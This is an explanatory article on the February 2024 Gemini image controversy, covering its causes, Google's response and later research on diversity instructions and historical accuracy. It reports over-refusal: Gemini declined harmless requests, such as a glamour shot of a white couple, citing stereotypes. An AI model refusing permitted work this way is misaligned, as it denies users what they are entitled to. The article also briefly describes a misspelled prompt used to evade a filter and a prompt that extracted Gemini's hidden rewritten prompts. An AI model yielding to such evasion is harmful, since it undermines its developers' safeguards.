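# Google's Gemini image generation controversy of February 2024

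## What Gemini produced and how Google responded

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers who were Black or Asian, a female pope, and American Founding Fathers who were Native American, Black or Asian. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Screenshots spread on X, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable". Google began restoring the feature to paying users about six months later, and to free users about a year later.

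### From a request to a picture

Tom's Guide's *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E* explained at the launch that the pictures came from Imagen 2, a text-to-image model separate from the language model that held the conversation. A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. In this kind of system, the user types a request (a prompt), the language model detects that the user wants a picture and sends a description to the image model, and the chatbot shows the results under a line or two of its own text. A refusal may not involve the image model at all, since the language model can decline before it passes anything on.

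Developers can step in at several points. Tuning is a broad term for adjusting a system's behaviour after its main training. In prompt rewriting, a language model edits the user's prompt before the image model receives it. A diversity instruction is text added to the prompt, or a rule for rewriting it, that asks for people of varied race or gender. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team who by 2024 worked at the AI company Hugging Face, gave The Washington Post (2024) an example in which "portrait of a chef" becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous", with the extra term perhaps picked at random. She also described a method without prompt rewriting, in which the system makes ten pictures, estimates the skin tone of the people in them, and moves pictures of darker-skinned people up into the four that the user sees.

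Mitchell was reasoning from outside Google, which declined to answer the Post's questions. *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, stated outright that Gemini rewrote prompts to add diversity, and noted that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had already done so inside ChatGPT.

Such a rule could misfire on historical prompts. It targets the default output, which is what a system shows when the prompt does not specify race or gender. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) contrasted "a judge" with "a judge from the 18th century". Neither prompt names a race, and neither does "a Founding Father", although the historical record largely establishes the race of the people described in the last two. A rule that checks only for missing racial terms will treat all three prompts alike.

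Developers had a reason to want some rule, because the default output of earlier generators was heavily skewed. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 faces generated by the open model Stable Diffusion for each of ten occupations with American labour statistics. Of the "software developer" faces, 99% were white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. Women held a slight majority of flight attendants' jobs but made up all of the flight attendants in the pictures. Another machine-learning model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the 43-point gap for software developers is large enough to allow for considerable error. Other groups appeared too, often in demeaning roles. The prompt for a terrorist produced brown,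 bearded faces, and "an Ethiopian man and his car" produced a scene of poverty, while the American version did not.

OpenAI's models had the same problem. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that DALL-E 2 showed no Black workers in 72% of the occupations tested, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change "applied at the system level" when a user asked for a person without specifying race or gender. The Washington Post points out that such rules cost far less than filtering the billions of captioned images a model trains on. But they are not very thorough. Bianchi and colleagues still found stereotypes in DALL-E after OpenAI added its guardrails, and *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) describes the mitigations then in use as only partial relief.

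Platformer also gives a commercial reason for varying the pictures. A chatbot usually has no information about who is using it or whom that person expects to see, so a varied set is more likely to include a picture that suits the user.

### The launch and the viral posts

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, the date on Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The main announcement, Google's *Bard’s latest updates*, offered the feature free in English in most countries and described filters against violent and sexual material and against pictures of named people. The filter on names may have shaped what came next, because a user who cannot ask for a particular statesman may ask for "a Founding Father" instead, and the image model has to invent a face. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, as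 SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports.

Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, dates the complaints to Wednesday 21 February. They seem to have begun earlier, since Fortune (2024) later reproduced a 20 February post about Gemini with the comment "This is not good." Over the next two days users posted dozens of examples, and the complaints combined different failures that are better considered separately.

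The best-known pictures showed historically inaccurate diversity. One user asked for "a 1943 German Solidier" and got what looked like Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniform. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the user misspelled the prompt deliberately to get past the filter that otherwise blocked Nazi imagery. Another account, @EndofWokeness, asked for a portrait of a Founding Father and received four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man. The same account asked for a pope and got an Indian woman and a Black man, and its request for a Viking produced a non-white man and a Black woman.

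Researchers use the term "demographic factuality" for how well the race and gender of the people shown match the historical record. By this measure, the images of the soldiers and the Founding Fathers are much harder to defend than some of the others. The Washington Post noted that although the Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, several cardinals then in contention for it were Black, and that archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

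Gemini also refused some harmless requests, a separate fault from inaccuracy. Engadget reports that when users tried the prompt "Generate a glamour shot of a [ethnicity] couple", Gemini produced pictures for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African", but for "white" it returned a message about the risk of perpetuating harmful stereotypes. This is over-refusal, in which a system declines a harmless request because it treats the request as sensitive, and in this case it differed by race.

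Some complaints were about neither refusals nor historical errors. A former Google employee posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that appeared to be mostly or entirely women of colour. At least in the American case, there was no historical fact to get wrong. The dispute is over what a small batch of invented people should look like when the real population is mixed.

Over the weekend of 24 and 25 February, attention moved to Gemini's written answers. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a screenshot in which Gemini replied that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. The pollster Nate Silver posted its reply to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, summarised that reply as equating the two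 men's influence. As quoted in BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, the reply called Musk's tweets insensitive, noted that Hitler's actions had killed millions, and absurdly left the ranking to each individual, but it did not state that the two were equal.

The evidence for the written answers is also thinner. BGR found that other users got similar replies about Musk and Hitler, but The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) could not reproduce either exchange on Monday 26 February with the paid version of the chatbot. Google may have changed the answers by then. Two days later, the reply to the Stalin question reported in NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) plainly blamed Stalin for millions of deaths. NDTV quotes a Google spokesperson who called a reported answer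 "appalling and inappropriate" and promised an update. It is not quite clear which answer the spokesperson meant, because NDTV uses the quote in a story about Musk and Hitler, whereas a Fox News report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 645* links it to an answer about paedophilia.

### Screenshots and newsroom tests

The screenshots are good evidence that Gemini produced such images, since Google never disputed them and reporters got similar results themselves. But they can't be used to estimate how often it failed. People post surprising results more than ordinary ones, some of the prompts were written to get past a filter, and nobody outside Google knew how many requests the app had handled. The Washington Post wrote at the time that it was unclear how widespread the problem was.

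Several newsrooms tested Gemini themselves before the pause. Robertson did so with a colleague's help for The Verge's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. CNN ran its tests the same day, 21 February, and reported them in *Google halts AI tool’s ability to produce images of people after backlash*. Fox News Digital tested the refusals repeatedly that week, and Fox Business published the results in *Google to pause Gemini image generation after AI refuses to show images*.

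| Tester | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson | The Founding Fathers | Group scenes of almost exclusively white men |
| Robertson | A US senator from the 1800s | People described as "diverse", apparently including Black and Native American women |
| Robertson | German soldiers; an American president from the 1800s | Refusal, on the desktop version |
| Robertson's colleague | A German soldier from 1943 | Apparently a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, on the mobile app |
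| CNN | A pope | A man and a woman, neither of them white |
| CNN | A white farmer in the South | Farmers introduced as being of various genders and ethnicities |
| CNN | An Irish grandma in a Dublin pub | Elderly white women |
| The Washington Post | A beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher, a gay couple | White people appeared for these prompts |
| Fox Business | A white person | Refusal that cited harmful stereotypes |
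| Fox Business | A Black person | An offer of images celebrating Black achievement, then pictures of well-known people |

These tests are small, and journalists choose striking prompts too. Still, Gemini had no blanket block on white faces, since they appeared in the results for the Post's handsome man and CNN's Irish grandmother. The historical failure was real. The Verge reproduced the German soldiers and found a new case in the senators (the first woman served in the Senate in 1922). CNN's farmer test also showed that Gemini could fail to follow an explicit request for a white person without refusing it.

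The Fox News test, which found that white people appeared to be the only racial group Gemini declined to show, is harder to interpret. Its pictures for "a Black person" were of Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and other real people, but Google had set its image generator to avoid named people, so the pictures probably came from the web. If so, the comparison reflects the chatbot's language model more than Imagen 2. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* could not replicate users' findings, and noted that Gemini had refused some journalists' requests for images of Black and white people alike.

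This disagreement may come partly from randomness, since such systems can produce different images from the same prompt. Google also said on 21 February that it was already working on the problem, so a reporter who failed to reproduce a screenshot that afternoon may have been testing a system that had changed since the morning.

### The pause and the return

Google first publicly admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" on X on 21 February. It said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that the feature was "missing the mark here". It did not mention the refusals, and Robertson notes that Google did not identify any particular image as wrong.

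The next day the company announced that it would pause generating images of people and release an improved version "soon"; Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) preserves both posts with their dates. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He admitted to both the inaccuracies and the refusals and blamed tuning, without saying which method he meant.

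Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 4.4% on Monday, 26 February, cutting its market value by more than $70 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports a larger loss of $96.9 billion, based on Dow Jones data and counted from the Thursday of the pause. Both outlets tied the fall to Gemini, though share prices rarely move for a single reason.

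Demis Hassabis, the head of the research division Google DeepMind, said that same Monday that the feature would return in the "next couple of weeks". In his memo on the evening of 27 February, Pichai addressed both the text answers and the pictures and promised changes to how Google tests and launches products.

The pause on images of people lasted six months instead of a couple of weeks. Google announced their return, along with a new image model, Imagen 3, on 28 August 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots* (2024) confirms the date. In *New in Gemini*, Google said images of people would arrive over the following days as an early-access version, starting in English, for subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans. It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively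 gory, violent or sexual scenes.

Free users got Imagen 3 well before they could use it to generate images of people. The model reached everyone on 10 October 2024 (Android Authority, 2024), but BGR's *Imagen 3 Image Generation Model Is Now Available All Gemini Users* quotes a message telling free users that images of people required a subscription. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found that some free accounts, but not yet all, could generate them. Ryan dates that change to February 2025 and describes a gradual rollout to people in the United States who used the app in English. By June 2026 the app was using another image model, Nano Banana, and Sharon (2026), in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, announced that eligible users in the United States could create free images that draw, with permission, on their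 own Google Photos.

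## What Google and its employees said about the cause and the testing

Raghavan published Google's fullest public account of the cause in a blog post the day after the pause. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world. He added that someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce an accurate picture.

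Raghavan named two faults. The tuning for variety had ignored "cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google wanted and refused harmless prompts. These faults need separate fixes, because a system that drew soldiers from 1943 correctly could still refuse to draw a white couple. The day before, Platformer had traced the refusals to prompt rewriting, guessed that they were a bug rather than a policy, and hoped that Google would say so. Raghavan did, writing that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

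His account of the inaccurate pictures says little about what caused them. "Tuning" could mean further training of the language model, further training of Imagen 2, a written instruction attached to each request, or some mixture of these. The meaning affects how long a repair would take, because an engineer can edit an instruction in an afternoon, while retraining requires new examples and new tests. The six-month pause suggests that Google did more than edit an instruction, although it was also replacing Imagen 2 in those months.

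Raghavan did not specify what he meant by "over time", and the feature had been public for only three weeks. Tests before the launch could have caught the model's growing caution if it developed before then. If it came from later updates, those tests could not have caught it, and the fault lay in how Google monitored the live product. Raghavan also did not say what tests Google ran before 1 February or who approved the launch, though he promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back.

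Near the end of the post, he added that all large language models are known to hallucinate, meaning that they present false output as fact. That is true, but it doesn't fit well with his own explanation that the pictures came from an adjustment Google had made on purpose and applied too broadly.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave much the same explanation at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 26 February. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) quotes him as saying that Google had wanted to show a "universal range of possibilities" and had applied a "well-intended feature" too bluntly. Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors* ties that admission to historical figures in particular. Hassabis also called the problem "one of the nuances that comes with advanced AI", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces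 Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). This claim is less convincing, because a rule without exceptions will misfire on historical prompts however advanced the model is.

### Pichai on bias, Brin on testing

In the staff memo of 27 February, which Albergotti published in full and Google confirmed, Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He did not say whom the bias was against or where it came from. Raghavan had called the images inaccurate, offensive and embarrassing, without using the word "bias". Pichai reported a "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" but gave no figure, and said Google would review what had happened.

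Pichai, Google's chief executive, then promised changes to the company's structure, new product guidelines, better launch processes, technical recommendations, and "robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are tests with a prepared set of prompts and scored results. In red-teaming, people look for prompts that make a system fail. By promising better launch processes, Pichai conceded, at least indirectly, that the old ones had let something through, but he did not say which step had failed.

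Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter than Raghavan and Pichai, who had promised more testing. Speaking at AGI House in San Francisco on 2 March, he said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation", and he thought the cause was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

Brin also discussed Gemini's written answers, saying that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply enough would also find answers that feel far left. Google knew it had tuned the image feature to show a range of people, so it had an obvious possible cause to investigate when complaints about the pictures arrived. Brin identified no comparable cause for the slant in the text, and more testing would measure that slant without explaining it.

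Brin estimated that Gemini was by then "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". The figure is much less useful because it covers only those cases. A team can score well by fixing the prompts people complained about, regardless of how the model handles prompts nobody has tried. Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people nine days earlier, so users who accepted Brin's invitation to try it again could check only the text.

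### The system that Pirate Wires reported

The only detailed description of the machinery comes from anonymous employees. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, published it in the online outlet Pirate Wires about a week after Pichai's memo. In his account a picture request went through these steps:

1. The user asks for a picture in the chat, and Gemini recognises the kind of request.
2. Gemini sends the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite prompts for diversity.
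3. The smaller model turns the prompt into several. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on.
4. A safety check looks for forbidden content in the new prompts, such as self-harm, children or real people.
5. The image model draws the pictures.
6. Another safety check examines the finished pictures, and the user receives those that pass.

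A third language model had done its work earlier, during training. It used Google's full diversity "preamble", which ran to several pages, to produce synthetic examples, presumably plain prompts paired with rewritten ones. The smaller model then learned from these examples through LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, in which B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536. (Solana gives no sizes, so these are only an illustration.)

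The appeal of such a design is probably speed and cost, since the small model learns the habits that the preamble describes and doesn't need several pages of instructions for every picture. The risk is that the model will miss exceptions. A written instruction can include "unless the prompt is historical", but a model that learns from examples will learn that exception only if enough of the examples show it.

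Rewriting the prompt for a mechanic does not make the picture less accurate, because there are mechanics of every race and gender. If a user types "a pope", the prompt leaves out race and gender, so a rewriter that works as Solana describes might produce prompts for an Indian woman in papal robes and a Black man in a mitre, which is roughly what users got. The check on the prompts finds no child, self-harm or named person. The image model draws what the new prompts describe, and the check on the pictures finds nothing forbidden. No step compares the result with the history of the papacy.

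It is less clear which step in this process caused the refusals. A request for "a white couple" breaks none of the safety rules that Solana lists, so the refusals most likely came from the chat model at the first step, before any rewriting. That would fit Raghavan's account, which treats the refusals as a separate fault.

The rewriting step has the best outside support of anything Solana's sources described. McKay, in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, reports that about two weeks before the pause, an AI specialist named Peter Gostev shared a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal the text it submitted for image generation. Gostev saw that Google's modified prompts explicitly added different ethnicities. This isn't proof, because a chatbot can invent an answer when asked for its hidden instructions, but Gostev's finding predates the controversy and matches what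 Solana's sources later said. Platformer also reported the rewriting as fact. Raghavan confirmed that Google aimed to show a range of people and that Gemini used Imagen 2, but he did not confirm the method.

Google later published measurements that point the same way. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on the model that replaced Imagen 2, describes a test that generated 100 images for each of 140 professions with both models and sorted the people by the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10. With Imagen 2, 71% of the images fell in the three lightest tones, 5% in tones 7 and 8, and none in the darkest two. Only 30% of the people whose gender was clear looked feminine. A model with that default output would be unlikely, by itself, to produce four Founding Fathers with no white man among them, so something in the Gemini app was probably counteracting that default. The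 figures don't establish that it was a rewriter, and the version Google measured may have differed from the one in the app.

The rest comes only from Solana's sources: the three language models, the LoRA training, the long preamble, and one insider's estimate that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on this work. Solana openly opposes Google's diversity policies, and he defines "overdiversification" as the technical term for erasing white people from history, which is not how an engineer would define it. But his technical outline is specific, describes ordinary methods, and is consistent with the pictures. It deserves more trust than his judgments do, though it remains unconfirmed.

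### Too little testing, or a warning that nobody acted on

Solana's most serious claim is that the Gemini team received a warning about overdiversification in the weeks before the launch. People close to the project told him this, and said the team understood that the diversity machinery also made harmless results worse. If so, Brin's explanation that Google tested too little is incomplete at best, because Google knew about the problem and failed to act. More tests and a wider choice of prompts would help Google detect problems, but here they would only have produced more warnings. Google would have needed a rule about which findings stop a launch, and a named person who has to apply it.

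Neither account is strong evidence. Brin spoke under his own name, but informally and with an "I think", and he had only recently returned to active work at the company. Insufficient testing is also the less embarrassing explanation for Google. Solana cites more than one source but no document, and he does not report who gave the warning, who received it, when, or in what form. The warning could have been a formal test result that included inaccurate images of popes, or it could equally have been an engineer's complaint that the mechanics looked contrived, which would not have alerted anyone to the images of German soldiers.

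The failure was easy to find. Gostev uncovered the added ethnicities within about a week of the launch, and anyone who typed "a pope" a few times would probably have seen the effect. So either nobody responsible for the launch tried a few obvious historical prompts, or somebody did and the launch went ahead.

Both could be partly true, because testers tend to find the failures they are looking for. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises a WIRED investigation which found that early prototypes of Bard, and of Gemini's image generator, had produced crude racial stereotypes. A team that has just spent months removing stereotypes will test for stereotypes, and may take a complaint about too much diversity as a sign that the fix is working. Solana also described Google as a company where teams rarely worked together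 and offers of help from outside the Gemini team got lost or ignored. If that is right, one group could have known about a problem that another group never tested for.

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available", though he was guessing from outside the company. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) gives some inside detail from unnamed people. Staff who worked on AI safety had felt disempowered over the previous year as Google sped up its launches. After the pause, a Google leader emailed trust and safety employees to ask for volunteers to be on standby over the weekend for "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". In the same week, Google laid off fewer than ten of the roughly 250 people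 in one trust and safety group, none of whom worked directly on Gemini. Google said it had long planned the cuts. The request for volunteers shows that Google could mobilise testers quickly once the failure was public, which gives Brin's account some support without ruling out an earlier warning.

Only Google's pre-launch records could settle the matter, and none of the executives' statements describes them. The warning is plausible but unproven, so inadequate testing of historical prompts is the safer conclusion on the present evidence.

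### What Google changed and what it disclosed

Pichai's list in February covered both the possibility that Google had failed to detect the faults and the possibility that it had failed to act on them. Evals and red-teaming help a company detect faults, while launch processes and structure determine whether it acts on them. He announced a reorganisation in April 2024 in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, which can be compared with the earlier promises.

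| Promised in February | Announced in April |
|---|---|
| Structural changes | Responsible AI teams move from Google Research to Google DeepMind; other responsibility teams have recently joined the central Trust and Safety team |
| Updated product guidelines | Nothing specific |
| Improved launch processes | Standard launch requirements for AI features, in progress |
| Robust evals and red-teaming | More investment in red-teaming and in broader tests of whether responses are accurate and follow the prompt |
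| Technical recommendations | Nothing specific |

The match is fairly close, and the February pictures lacked both of the qualities in "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts". Pichai also wrote that the moves would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level", which would address the complaint by Solana's sources that nobody could tell who was responsible. But he did not mention the controversy in the note, or the review he had promised in February. He presented the changes as continuing a year's work to simplify the company and speed it up, so some of them may already have been under way. He also did not say what the launch requirements were or who could block a launch that failed them.

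Moving the responsibility teams closer to the people who build the models lets them raise problems earlier, but it may also make it harder for them to oppose colleagues in their own division. Google had partly addressed this problem by August 2024. According to *Imagen 3*, a group outside the development team runs what Google calls assurance evaluations, using prompts that it keeps out of training. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviews the results before it decides on a release. Google also paid outside groups to test the model with methods they chose themselves.

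*Imagen 3* also comes closest to disclosing tests for the February failures. Google's red-teamers looked specifically for "historical inaccuracies". Assurance testers looked for mismatches between a picture and the demographic group in the prompt, including groups defined by history or culture, a category that includes popes and the Founding Fathers. Google reported that the model "matched user expected behavior" but gave no number of prompts, examples or failure rate. It said that a model that refused every request would break no policy but would still fail its users, and it published no refusal rate.

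By contrast, it gave detailed figures for default output. The share of profession images in the three lightest skin tones fell from 71% with Imagen 2 to 59% with Imagen 3. In a different test with generic prompts for people, the share of prompts that produced pictures of only one perceived gender fell from 50% to about 15%. If an image model varies the people it depicts by default, there is less need to rewrite users' prompts, but Google did not say whether the app still did so.

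A larger limitation is that these tests cover the image model, while the trouble in February probably came from what Google had built around it. Imagen 2 could have passed a test on "a pope" and the app would still have failed, because the app may never have passed those words to the model. Google mentions separate safety evaluations of the products that use Imagen 3, but the report contains no results from them.

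Google disclosed less on these points as it moved image generation to newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists red-teaming, assurance evaluations and a review before release. Its scores are Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer one model's picture to another's. On a test labelled "Factuality - Edu", the new model scored 1169 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 1050. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means raters would choose the newer model about two times in three. Google advertises "historically accurate scenes" in the card but also lists factuality among the model's remaining weaknesses. It gives no figure for demographic factuality, for the mix of people in default output, or for over-refusal.

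Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) has the same gaps. Its factuality score is for infographics, where the model rated 1074 by itself and 1114 with a reasoning mode, text search and image search all switched on. Its diversity measure is for artistic style. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the underlying language model, reports a change of −10.4% in "unjustified refusals". A comparable figure for image requests would be directly relevant to over-refusal, one of the two faults that Raghavan admitted.

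Google released another model to the public before publishing its evaluation results. The May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* listed the Gemini app among the places where people could already use the model, but postponed the results, including those for image generation, until Google released the model to developers. Google has since updated that card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, with a card from October 2026.

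Google wrote in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* that it red-teams products as well as models. It also listed among its safeguards "conditional system instructions", which the system adds only in certain circumstances. Google did not connect these instructions with the diversity of people in pictures, but the 2024 tuning lacked a condition of that kind.

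## What experiments and later audits show

Researchers outside Google could not test the system that produced the February pictures because Google had stopped it from generating people, so they tested other image models. Their results show how a diversity instruction or a prompt rewriter can distort a picture, but the claim that Google's system worked the same way is an inference.

### Adding a diversity instruction to historical prompts

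Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, ran the experiment closest to the Gemini episode. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 historical cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names an event, a group that took part, and the races or genders in that group. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed the events and then labelled them from Wikipedia passages. Two volunteers checked 100 of the race cases and found 92.5% of the labels correct.

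The team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to show the faces of the people in each case, then repeated the request with a diversity instruction. They tried two wordings. One asked for people from diverse racial groups, and the other supposed that anyone could fill the role irrespective of race. A face classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and two of the scores work like this:

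- Accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7
- Excess diversity = (groups shown − groups present in history) / 7

Suppose only white people took part in an event, but the picture shows white, Black, Indian and East Asian faces. The picture correctly includes one of the seven groups and correctly leaves out three, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. It also shows three groups that did not take part, so its excess diversity is 3/7, or 43%.

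These scores suit crowd scenes better than portraits. A picture of the same event showing only Black people would get 5/7 for accuracy and zero for excess diversity, although everyone shown would be the wrong race. Many of Gemini's best-known failures were pictures of one person, such as a pope, and DoFaiR's scores would understate those errors.

Without an instruction, DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% for accuracy on race, getting about two and a half of the seven categories wrong in an average picture. With either instruction, it got about three wrong, and its excess diversity rose from 19% to about 30%, or from 1.3 surplus groups per picture to a little over two. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from about 64% to 61% with one wording and 59% with the other.

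Wan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by having a language model work on the prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. The language model reasoned step by step in one version, recalled facts about who took part in another, and read relevant Wikipedia passages in a third.

| Prompt for DALL-E 3 | Accuracy (first / second wording) | Excess diversity (first / second wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction alone | 56.6% / 56.4% | 28.4% / 31.0% |
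| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% / 62.9% | 21.1% / 23.5% |
| With recalled facts | 66.1% / 60.9% | 22.0% / 26.3% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% / 69.5% | 15.0% / 14.4% |

The Wikipedia version performed best, and even beat DALL-E 3 run without a diversity instruction. But the comparison favours it somewhat, because the team retrieved its passages in the same way as those used to make the answer key. Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy on race, but it could also produce serious errors. In one case the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part in an event, then generated a plan to change that because the instruction asked for diversity.

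The experiment supports Raghavan's account that Google applied a rule for variety to cases that needed an exception. It is a weaker guide to the size of the effect, since an average loss of eight points is much milder than four Founding Fathers, none of them a white man. Google's instruction may have been stronger than the two tested here, and users shared the worst results they got.

DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts, so its score "without an instruction" already includes whatever OpenAI's rewriter added. Stable Diffusion doesn't rewrite prompts, so it gives a cleaner comparison, but it follows long prompts poorly, which may be why the instruction changed its pictures less. Both models got more than a third of the categories wrong even without the instruction to show diversity.

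### Historical errors without a diversity instruction

That poor starting point matters because the obvious fix for Gemini was to remove the diversity instruction. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) examined how image models depict the past when the prompt doesn't mention diversity. They gave three open models, none of them Google's, prompts of the form "a person [activity] in the [time period]". They used 100 timeless activities, such as farming and listening to music, and ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. Each model produced ten images per prompt, for a dataset of 30,000 images called HistVis.

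The models generally showed too many white people, although less so in pictures of the 21st century. In some categories, including religion and agriculture, they showed too many people who were not white. FLUX.1 showed too many men even in pictures of cooking, but too many women in pictures of education in the 17th and 18th centuries. The activity seems to have influenced the pictures more than the date did. The models also put objects in the wrong period, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. The automated check flagged such anachronisms in a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1930s.

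The demographic findings need more caution than the findings about anachronisms. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had no historical records for prompts like "a person farming in the 17th century", so they compared the pictures with percentages that GPT-4o estimated. The prompts also don't name a country, and a plausible 17th-century farmer looks different in Bengal than in Saxony. The researchers call their baseline coarse and use it only to find large departures from it. A laptop in the 1930s is wrong in any country, but the check for anachronisms was also imperfect, agreeing with human judges 75% of the time.

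Without Google's diversity instruction, Gemini probably would not have drawn Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Its pictures would still have contained historical errors, and on this evidence those errors would have tended to show too many white people.

### Fairness tests that reward equal treatment

Google could have tested Gemini for bias and still missed the problem, depending on the tests it chose. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward treating every group alike. A typical benchmark changes the race of a job applicant and counts any change in the model's answer as bias. That test makes sense for hiring, but a system can pass it and still fail on history, where the right answer often depends on the group in question.

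Researchers call the missing ability "difference awareness", meaning that a model distinguishes between groups when it should. To measure it, they wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions, 16,000 in all, and half of the questions in each set call for a distinction. Four sets contain factual questions, such as whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews (under American law it may). The other four contain questions whose answers depend on values that a reader could dispute, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

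Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of those answers and the distinctions the model makes where none is warranted. If a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 that don't, it scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. Random guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

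Gemini's February failures fit both kinds of error. It ignored a relevant difference between groups when it drew German soldiers from 1943, and it treated groups differently without good reason when it accepted a request for a Chinese couple but refused the same request for a white couple. A test with only one of the two scores would have missed one of these errors.

Wang and colleagues tested ten language models on their questions in late 2024. Google's open model Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness, so Google could not have counted on a stronger model alone to fix the problem.

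When the team tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. In one kind of reversal, especially close to the Gemini case, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would, after being told to be fair, answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness, but they also led the models to make more distinctions where none belonged.

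The questions were in text, and Gemini was not among the models tested. The paper also warns that multiple-choice scores may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Still, the result about instructions is relevant to the prompt rewriter that Solana's sources described, because the rewriter was a language model following an instruction about diversity.

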